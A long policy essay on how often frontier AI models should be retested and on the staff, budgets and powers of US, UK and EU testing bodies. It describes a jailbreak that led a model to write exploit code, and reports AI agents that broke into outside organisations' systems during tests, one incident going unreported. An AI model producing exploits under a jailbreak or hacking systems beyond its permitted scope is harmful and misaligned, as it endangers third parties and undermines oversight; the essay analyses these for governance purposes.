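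Continual learning changes a model's weights, whereas a chatbot can remember a user's name or look up a document without changing them. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights. In January 2026 the Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models.

If such a model updated itself every day, a six-month schedule would test only about one version in 180. The Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved a set distance from its tested state. Each new version has to be compared with the one that passed the full test. If harmful responses rose from 2 to 4 per cent over ten weeks, or 0.2 percentage points a week, detecting the first week's rise at the usual statistical standard would take about 81,000 prompts for each version.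 Detecting the full ten-week rise would take 1,140. An operator who only compared each week's version with the previous week's would probably never notice the rise.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily test that wrongly reports a change one time in twenty would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The operator could use a stricter standard, or respond to an alarm by running a second test on new prompts.

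Testing may change a model that learns from every conversation, and could teach it to pass the tests. Testers can avoid this by using a copy with learning switched off. The operator should keep dated copies of the weights and a log of what the model learned, so that the operator can return to an earlier version if the model fails a test.

The Initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, which could reveal damage before behaviour changes. The methods are immature, and choosing what to check is difficult. For example, the weakened models that Cao and colleagues studied would have passed a check on whether they still recognised harmful requests.

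### Frequent light tests and rare deep ones

OpenAI's 2025 framework divides capability tests into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated and apply to every covered model before deployment. Deep dives can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside assessors. A high score on the automated tests can lead to a deep dive. OpenAI also uses periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work, but the framework doesn't set how often these should happen.

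A light test can be very cheap. If generating and grading each answer costs two cents, a test of 1,140 prompts costs about $23, or about $1,200 a year if run weekly. Tests in which an agent works for hours cost much more. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Continuous monitoring can also be expensive. Constantin put the extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

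Frequent testing reduces the chance of missing a problem through bad luck. A test that detects a given change 80 per cent of the time misses it 20 per cent of the time, but three tests with independent errors would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. For their errors to be independent, the tests would need new prompts, since a model tends to repeat its answers to old ones. Repetition doesn't help if every test misses the same problem, such as misbehaviour that only a certain phrase triggers. Finding such a problem requires people to try new approaches, and Anthropic's three-month schedule was taking time away from that work.

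Automation can free staff for repeat testing, but a company can also use it to justify shorter reviews. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

The best arrangement is to run light tests often and use them to decide when a deep test is urgent. Suppose the margin is a factor of four, capability doubles every four months, and a monthly light test triggers a deep one after the first doubling. A second doubling, four months after the first, would use up the margin. Detecting the first doubling may take up to a month, and the deep test and response take two more, leaving the developer at least one month to spare.

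If the doubling time falls to 2.2 months, the same plan could finish almost a month late. The developer could fix this by running light tests weekly and starting the deep test after half a doubling, when capability has risen by about 40 per cent. That would again leave about a month to spare. There still needs to be a maximum interval between deep tests, because the light tests may measure the wrong skill.

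### A schedule for three cases

A workable schedule would require different tests for a small fine-tune, a major update and a release of weights.

| Case | Before use or release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Small customer fine-tune | Light test of refusals and of the new use | Light test of each new version, after a relevant event, and at least once a year |
| Major update by the developer | Deep test before the model does substantial work inside the company | Monthly light tests, with a deep test within six months or sooner if the formula requires it |
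| Open-weight release | Deep test of versions that skilled attackers have fine-tuned | Light test every three months, and a deep test after a major new tool or elicitation method |

Suppose a company does a small fine-tune of the 70-billion-parameter model, using 1 billion tokens of its own customer-service records. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not ordinarily require extra safety measures for a fine-tuned model if the parent was below the "High" capability threshold. That is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but not for refusals. The company should give the parent and the fine-tuned model the same 1,140 harmful prompts, or fewer if their answers largely agree, and add questions about the new use. If it turns reasoning off to save money, it should also test the fine-tuned model with reasoning off.

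Once the company has fine-tuned the model, the weights stay the same, so monthly tests would add little. The company would have reason to test again if it gave the model access to customers' payment accounts, or if someone published a new way around the model's refusals. The original developer should tell its customers if it finds that the parent model is more capable than it thought. The company can prove which version it tested by keeping a hash of the weights with the test result.

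The major update needs a deep test because the parent model's results may no longer describe the updated model's capabilities. Light tests can start on checkpoints during training. The developer should finish the deep test before the model does unsupervised research, and the waiting period should be long enough for the test and any response. If the test finds a margin of four, the next deep test could wait 6.6 months under METR's doubling time, so the six-month maximum applies. If the doubling time were 2.2 months instead, the next deep test would be due after 2.3 months. With a margin of two, even an immediate test would barely leave time to respond, so the developer should add safeguards before continuing. An embedded assessor could confirm the dates and choose some of the tests.

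An open-weight release is different because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. The margin at release therefore has to last for as long as people are likely to use the model. If that is three years, and better tools and prompts double what users can get from it every 12 months, the margin must be at least

2^(36/12) = 8

If the doubling takes six months, the margin must be a factor of 64. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a narrow pass is much more worrying for a model whose weights are published than for one the developer can still change.

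Testing a model again after its weights are published can help warn the people who might have to deal with the consequences, such as software maintainers or companies that screen DNA orders, though it can't fix the copies already in use. The results can also inform the decision on whether to publish the next model. Anyone can run these tests, so a government can check the results without the developer's permission.

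## The staff, money and access that testing and inspection require

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but a government needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. It also needs skilled testers, secure computers and the money to pay for both. In 2026 the United States set up a system for testing advanced models before release, yet its civilian testing centre, CAISSI, has only $10 million a year.

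### One test from agreement to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model and lets a government examine it for 30 days beforehand.

The testers and the developer first need an access agreement. Lawyers and engineers should write it together, because lawyers will think of trade secrets and engineers will know to ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since refusals can hide its abilities. The agreement should also settle whether the testers may fine-tune the model, read its reasoning and publish their findings.

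President Trump signed an executive order on such testing on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which mostly protect the developer. It doesn't mention an unrestricted version of the model or the developer's own test records, so officials have to negotiate for both.

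The testers then need a secure place to work. If they use the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are, but the developer may be able to see the test questions, so classified tests can't be run there. If the government hosts the model, it has to protect it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A government therefore needs security engineers before it can make much use of its testers.

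Elicitation is likely to take up most of the 30 days. Machine-learning engineers have to connect the model to suitable tools, try many prompts and let it attempt long tasks repeatedly, and they start with much less experience of the model than its developers. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide significant compute. This would save time, but the developer's staff would influence how thoroughly the testers probe the model. The government needs its own engineers who can tell when an obvious method is missing.

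Testing also requires specialists who can judge what the scores mean. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into practice systems. A specialist has to decide whether these test the ability to attack real targets or only to solve puzzles. A biologist may find that a test of pathogen knowledge mostly measures knowledge of general microbiology.

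Part of this judgement is secret, because the executive order requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough for the government to review. Secrecy helps because developers can't train their models on test questions they have never seen. The national standards institute, NIST, seeks a similar advantage with a platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But fewer people can find mistakes in a classified test, because they need both a security clearance and experience with advanced models.

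Statisticians then work out how much the results can support. Suppose the model fails all 100 attempts at a hacking challenge. If its true success rate were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing no success would be

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

so the test rules out rates above about 3 per cent, at the usual standard. An attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts might still succeed 30 times. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety arguments. It also notes that repeating a test often exposes errors in the original software, or shows that a small change of wording alters the result.

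Finally, officials write a report and decide who may read it. The developer needs enough detail to fix problems, but the same detail could help an attacker. A public version could leave out the test questions but still state which model version the government tested, how long the testers had, and how large a danger they could have missed.

| Step | Skills | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Contract law, machine learning | A suitable version of the model and its records |
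| Secure system | Computer security | Protected servers, access logs |
| Elicitation | Machine learning, software engineering | Compute, tools, time |
| Expert judgement | Hacking, biology, chemistry | Security clearances, unpublished test questions |
| Analysis | Statistics, test design | Full transcripts, repeat runs |
| Disclosure | Technical writing, security review | Permission to publish |

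### What the public bodies can afford

CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million.

For a rough idea of what $10 million buys, suppose CAISSI spends half of it on staff who each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads. That pays for about 17 people. The centre's parent institute already had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISSI (then still CAISI) added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). If each of the five companies released four major models a year, the other half of the budget would provide

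$5 million / 20 = $250,000

for the compute and tools in each test. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed a computing budget in the millions. With eight times the money and the same split, UK AISI could spend $2 million per test, which is much closer to what a skilled attacker might spend.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reported in November that the government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

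UK AISI also tests American models. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total searching for ways around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The EU AI Office can commission independent evaluations, so it may need fewer testers of its own. But it still needs technical staff to tell the evaluators what to do and to notice when a developer avoids a question in its documents. A lawyer can confirm that a company has supplied a required test report, but will probably not notice that the testers gave the model too little time to finish its tasks.

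BIS has far more money than CAISI, but it also has to enforce controls on a wide range of goods besides AI chips. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between the bureau's resources and its workload, and they describe its technology as outdated.

Inspectors are probably not the largest expense. If BIS visited each of 100 data centres twice a year, and each visit occupied two inspectors for a week, including travel and the report, it would need 400 inspector-weeks a year, or about nine full-time inspectors.

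Following up alarms could require many more people. In the earlier example of a location system that checks a million chips a day, 1,000 of the daily checks fail for innocent reasons. If each failure takes half an hour to explain, the work would take 500 hours a day and occupy more than 60 people. Exporters could do much of this work, and software could group failures that share a cause.

Inspectors also need good records, because they can't notice that a chip is missing unless they know it should be there. Avellar and Grunewald propose that before a visit, the company send the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and logs showing when the chips arrived. They suggest that BIS build an online platform where companies upload these documents and language models check them for inconsistencies. This should cost much less than hiring people to read every invoice, though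 forged documents that agree with one another would still pass.

### The American testing framework

The June executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

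Thirty days is short for a deep test. If setting up the secure system takes a week and analysis takes another week, testers have about 16 days with the model. The earlier calculations of how often to retest allowed two months for testing and response together.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August but gave no details of how they would measure hacking ability or report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework drew more public interest because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

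The White House planned to share its framework for testing AI models only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House still hadn't published it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

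Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings about it. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part. The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

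Testing a nearly finished model gives results that are more relevant to the version customers will use. But it leaves the developer little time to fix problems, and it doesn't cover the earlier period of internal use.

The framework excludes open models, which is odd because nobody can recall weights once they are published. One possible defence is that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a closed model will usually reach a dangerous level first. Even so, testing an open model would be most useful to the government before its release, when a bad result could still change the decision to release it.

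Money and staff are just as uncertain. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as developing the benchmark. The order tells the government's personnel office to expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, which may help with the hacking tests, but it doesn't provide for tests of biological or chemical risks.

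The new arrangement also made testing less visible. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) questioned the White House about the reported instruction. The centre was still not publishing in November. Classified questions are a good reason to withhold some details, but not to stop publishing unclassified results.

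### The technical basis of the June withdrawal

Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

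Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government has not published the letter. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The public therefore knows about the order's technical basis mainly from Anthropic, the company it affected.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

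This comparison should come first, because withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop people who can already get the same help from models on general release. A team with the Amazon report and access to the other models could probably repeat the comparison within days. The public record doesn't show whether the government did so before it sent the letter.

But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers tried. To find out whether the same jailbreak could unlock more of the underlying model's ability, testers would have to try it on harder targets and compare the results with Mythos 5's. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own findings would be better evidence than Anthropic's description of them.

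The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners have since started work on one, which would score four things: how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are correct. But Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which sounds easy for others to find. The overall score would therefore depend on how the criteria are weighted, which is partly for governments to decide.

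Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported method. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The reported statement doesn't identify a test that the model had failed and then passed.

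The episode also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. If developers need the government's approval in practice, the quality of its testing matters much more, because a mistaken result can take a useful product off the market or, possibly worse, clear a dangerous one.

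### Assessors inside the companies

Some private assessors now have better access than a 30-day review would give them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

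OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Assessors who stay inside a company can see how staff use a model before release, read internal records, ask follow-up questions and learn which monitoring systems work in practice. A government tester who receives a nearly finished model for a month sees little of this. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority with legal powers, these assessors are there because the companies agreed to admit them.

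METR's work on Anthropic's Risk Report shows how much access can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed that claim in October, and its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

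METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

Officials can't rely on the review's conclusion for long, because it rests on the model's limited capabilities and becomes weaker with each more capable model. They also can't weigh the withheld examples without seeing them. A government that wants to use such a review should therefore have its own cleared staff read the full version, including anything the company removed before publication.

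### Checking a contractor's work

Governments will have to buy some of this expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the American framework because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision.

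These centres would have little reason to please a developer, but they depend on government contracts, so they might hesitate to contradict the agency that hires them. Publishing even a short summary of their findings would make that pressure easier to notice.

The government must write the question itself, whoever does the testing. A contractor asked whether a model can "assist with cyberattacks" could answer yes after an afternoon's work, since almost any capable model can help a little. The government has to specify what kind of attacker it is worried about, what tools that attacker already has, and how much extra help would be unacceptable.

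Its staff should also be able to check the contractor's scoring. Suppose a contractor marked 5 per cent of the model's answers wrongly. If officials choose 60 transcripts at random and read them, the chance that they include at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

One specialist might read all 60 transcripts in a few days. But the government needs the right to see them in full, and it needs a specialist who can recognise a dangerous answer, because a generalist could miss every mistake.

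Transcripts show only the methods that the contractor tried. To check whether it missed better ones, officials could give it a model in which they have hidden an ability that appears only with the right prompts or training. If the contractor often fails to find the ability, officials should put little trust in the low scores it reports for real models. The government would need a few engineers who can build such models, and should change the hidden ability each time so that contractors can't prepare for it.

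Officials should also rerun part of the test themselves, concentrating on results close to the pass mark. They can't do this if the government's access to the model ends when the contractor finishes, so the original agreement has to allow enough time for the rerun.

BIS would face the same task if it used private auditors to inspect chips. Avellar and Grunewald favour accrediting auditors because the bureau can't visit every site, but no accreditation system exists yet. If auditors made 200 visits a year, BIS inspectors could repeat 20 of them, chosen at random, without telling the auditors in advance. The inspectors should go within days of the first visit, or an auditor could blame any difference on chips that had moved since then. By the earlier estimate of two inspectors for a week, the 20 repeat visits would take 40 weeks of work a year, slightly less than one full-time job.

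## Whether government technical staff should advise or carry out the rules

A government can confine its engineers to writing reports for the people who make decisions, or it can have them draft the rules, run the tests and penalise the firms that fail. Suppose an engineer at the US Bureau of Industry and Security repeats an auditor's visit to a data centre and finds 40 chips missing. The engineer knows the evidence better than anyone else in the bureau. But whether the exporter should lose its licence also depends on the buyer's explanation, relations with the host country and how much risk the government will accept.

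### Which jobs need engineers every day

| Job | Example | Hands-on technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing legislators | Explaining what a timed reply can prove | Occasional, but the adviser needs recent experience |
| Drafting definitions | Deciding what counts as a modified model | In bursts, with trials on real models |
| Writing standards | Setting the number of prompts in a test | Continuous, because methods change |
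| Running tests | Trying to bring out a model's full ability | Continuous |
| Inspecting | Checking that a server is real and running | Continuous |
| Deciding licences | Weighing the risk of diversion against trade | Little, if good advice is at hand |
| Enforcing | Proving a violation and setting the penalty | Mostly legal, with engineers as witnesses |

Testers and inspectors have to keep practising. Methods for eliciting a model's capabilities change within months, and an inspector who rarely handles servers might mistake dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case for real ones. A licensing official can manage with a good briefing, as long as a colleague can answer follow-up questions.

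Writing definitions into rules requires technical experience as well as legal drafting. A lawyer can draft the EU's one-third compute threshold or one 5,000 times lower, but choosing between them takes someone who has fine-tuned models and measured the results.

### Rules that fail on the way down

A sensible law can turn into a bad instruction several levels below the people who wrote it. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) gives the example of FISMA, the US law on the security of federal computer systems. It offers about 300 security controls, from which a software team should choose the ones that suit its system. In practice, teams have to implement all 300, because officials at several levels must approve the plan, few of them can judge it, and compliance officers have good reason to be cautious. The unnecessary controls can add months or years and take time away from testing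 the software.

Even fairly relaxed officials can produce this result. If a tailored plan needs six signatures and each official independently approves nine plans in ten, the share that gets through is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent

A team that knows these odds will probably submit the full checklist.

A retesting rule could fail in the same way. Suppose it requires firms to choose tests that suit the change they made. A compliance office without engineers might demand every test on the list from a hospital that made a trivial change, and might accept a completed list from a firm that never tested its model with reasoning switched off.

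Pahlka writes about agencies' own software and use of AI, so the essay is only indirect evidence about regulating developers. But its remedy applies to both. Information has to travel up the hierarchy as well as down, so that people who build and measure things can correct the instructions they receive. Engineers who arrive after a rule is final can't do this easily. They may notice that a threshold covers the wrong models, but changing it could take another round of rulemaking, which Pahlka puts at four years on average for the US federal process. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would double

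48 / 4.3 ≈ 11 times

in those four years, which is roughly a 2,000-fold increase. Legislators can avoid some of this delay by writing the aim into the law and leaving the numbers to a standard that technical staff can revise.

People who carry out a rule also learn what it should have required. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. The agency later began to assess each state's nuclear capabilities as a whole, using many sources of information. A chip rule that sends inspectors only to registered data centres could similarly miss unregistered ones.

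Agencies sometimes fail to carry out rules at all. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites a 2023 study of US agencies' own use of AI, which could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that key federal directives required. Agencies may have taken some of the others without leaving a public record, but nearly half of the agencies failed to publish a required list of their AI systems. Langevin considers a shortage of suitable staff central to the problem, and says that agencies lack product managers and procurement specialists as well as machine-learning experts.

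### What a separate adviser can do

The US Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress technical advice from the early 1970s until 1995, but had no power over any company or agency. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its reports usually set out several options without recommending one, which made it harder for either party to dismiss them as the other side's work.

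This independence let the office publish unwelcome conclusions. In 1984 it released a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, concluded that a near-perfect missile shield in space was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. An engineer employed by the missile-defence programme could hardly have published it. But the office could only advise, and Congress continued to fund the programme.

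Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans had won both houses and promised to cut spending. An office that only advises is easy to cut because nothing visibly stops when its staff leave. If the Bureau of Industry and Security closed its licensing desk, exporters would complain the same week, whereas Congress could go on passing laws without the Office of Technology Assessment.

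Companies may also be more candid with someone who can't punish them. American aviation has relied on this since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can penalise pilots, so NASA, which can't, collects their confidential reports of mistakes. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that the pilot reported promptly. Similarly, when METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, it saw examples that the company had withheld from the public. Anthropic might have shared less with a body that could fine it. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the questions become awkward.

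Separation is also meant to stop officials from adjusting a risk estimate to fit a decision they have already made. The US National Research Council examined this problem in 1983, mainly for chemicals that might cause cancer. It told agencies to keep assessing a risk distinct from deciding what to do about it, but it did not recommend moving assessment into a separate organisation. That seems right for AI too. Different people can write the assessment and the decision while working closely enough that the testers answer the decision-maker's question.

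### Britain's institute and the EU AI Office

UK AISI tests models and advises ministers, but it doesn't regulate. Developers of closed models give it access voluntarily. It publishes research, testing software and some of its results, including those from tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models it ran with its American counterpart in 2024. Its staff therefore keep their practical skills without having to enforce rules against the companies. But if a developer refuses access or ignores a bad result, ministers can only try to persuade it or ask Parliament for a new law.

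The EU AI Office can both test models and act on the results. The Commission can demand documents, impose fines, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

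In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the Office. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found supervision very cooperative until the requests went out.

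The Office's hardest cases so far involve AI agents that hacked outside organisations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a distributor of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

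The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the public record shows requests for information from the Office, but no fine and no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

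Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, because the companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. Anyone who tests agents today would raise this problem during drafting, but far fewer people would have done so in 2023, when legislators were negotiating the Act. Engineers therefore need both a role in drafting a law and a way to propose changes once they have seen how it works.

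Legal powers don't give the Office independent information either. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for compute and test results. Some expertise is outside the Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a suspected systemic risk. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, doesn't enforce the AI Act but was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

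### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI formally belongs to the Commerce Department and has no power to compel developers. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal, according to ABC News.

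Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public's interest. Defenders expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders should be closer to the decisions because there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

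The defenders have a point about access, because even a good test can't inform a decision if nobody reads the result beforehand. When the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, testers with direct access to the White House might have persuaded it to compare the model with others first.

The record on openness favours the critics. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported the order to stop publishing on 10 June, about two months after Lutnick's reported invitation. The timing doesn't prove that White House involvement caused the halt, because the executive order on classified testing had also just come into force. But in November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information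 on AI Testing Framework*, after the administration had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

A government testing body can report to politicians and still publish its results. ABC News compares CAISSI with the federal car-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, publishes its figures on dates set in advance. President Trump fired its commissioner in August 2025, hours after the bureau had published a weak jobs report. A fixed schedule for unclassified AI results would offer the same limited protection, since officials could still dismiss the testers but would find it harder to withhold a particular result unnoticed.

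| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None, access is voluntary | Can demand information and access, order changes or a recall, and impose fines | None of its own, access is voluntary |
| Reporting line | Government ministers | European Commission | Commerce Department formally, a White House office informally |
| Who acts on a bad result | Ministers, by persuasion | The Commission | The White House or an agency with legal powers |
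| Publication | Research and some test results | Guidelines, but little about open cases | Reports on models stopped in June 2026 |

Combining the British and European arrangements looks best. The EU's powers deal with developers that refuse to cooperate, while UK AISI's publishing lets outsiders find mistakes. CAISSI currently has neither advantage, although it may have more influence inside the White House than outsiders can see.

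### Accredited private auditors

A government can also let private firms test and inspect while it makes the decisions itself. The United States does this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP, in which accredited assessors examine a service's security and federal agencies decide whether to authorise it. The Federation of American Scientists used FedRAMP as the template for its plan to have federally funded research centres assess frontier models.

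Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited auditors carry out every step of an on-site chip inspection, from checking documents beforehand to writing the final report. BIS would still impose civil penalties, and the Justice Department would bring criminal cases. The advantage is that the number of auditors could grow with the number of exported chips without Congress first having to fund more inspectors.

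When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because reporting problems may lose it the client to an auditor that doesn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but Anthropic and OpenAI did select their own embedded assessors. The proposed clearinghouse would take over accreditation and funding to make assessors less dependent on the companies they examine.

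There is good evidence from pollution control that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits. Normally, factories picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

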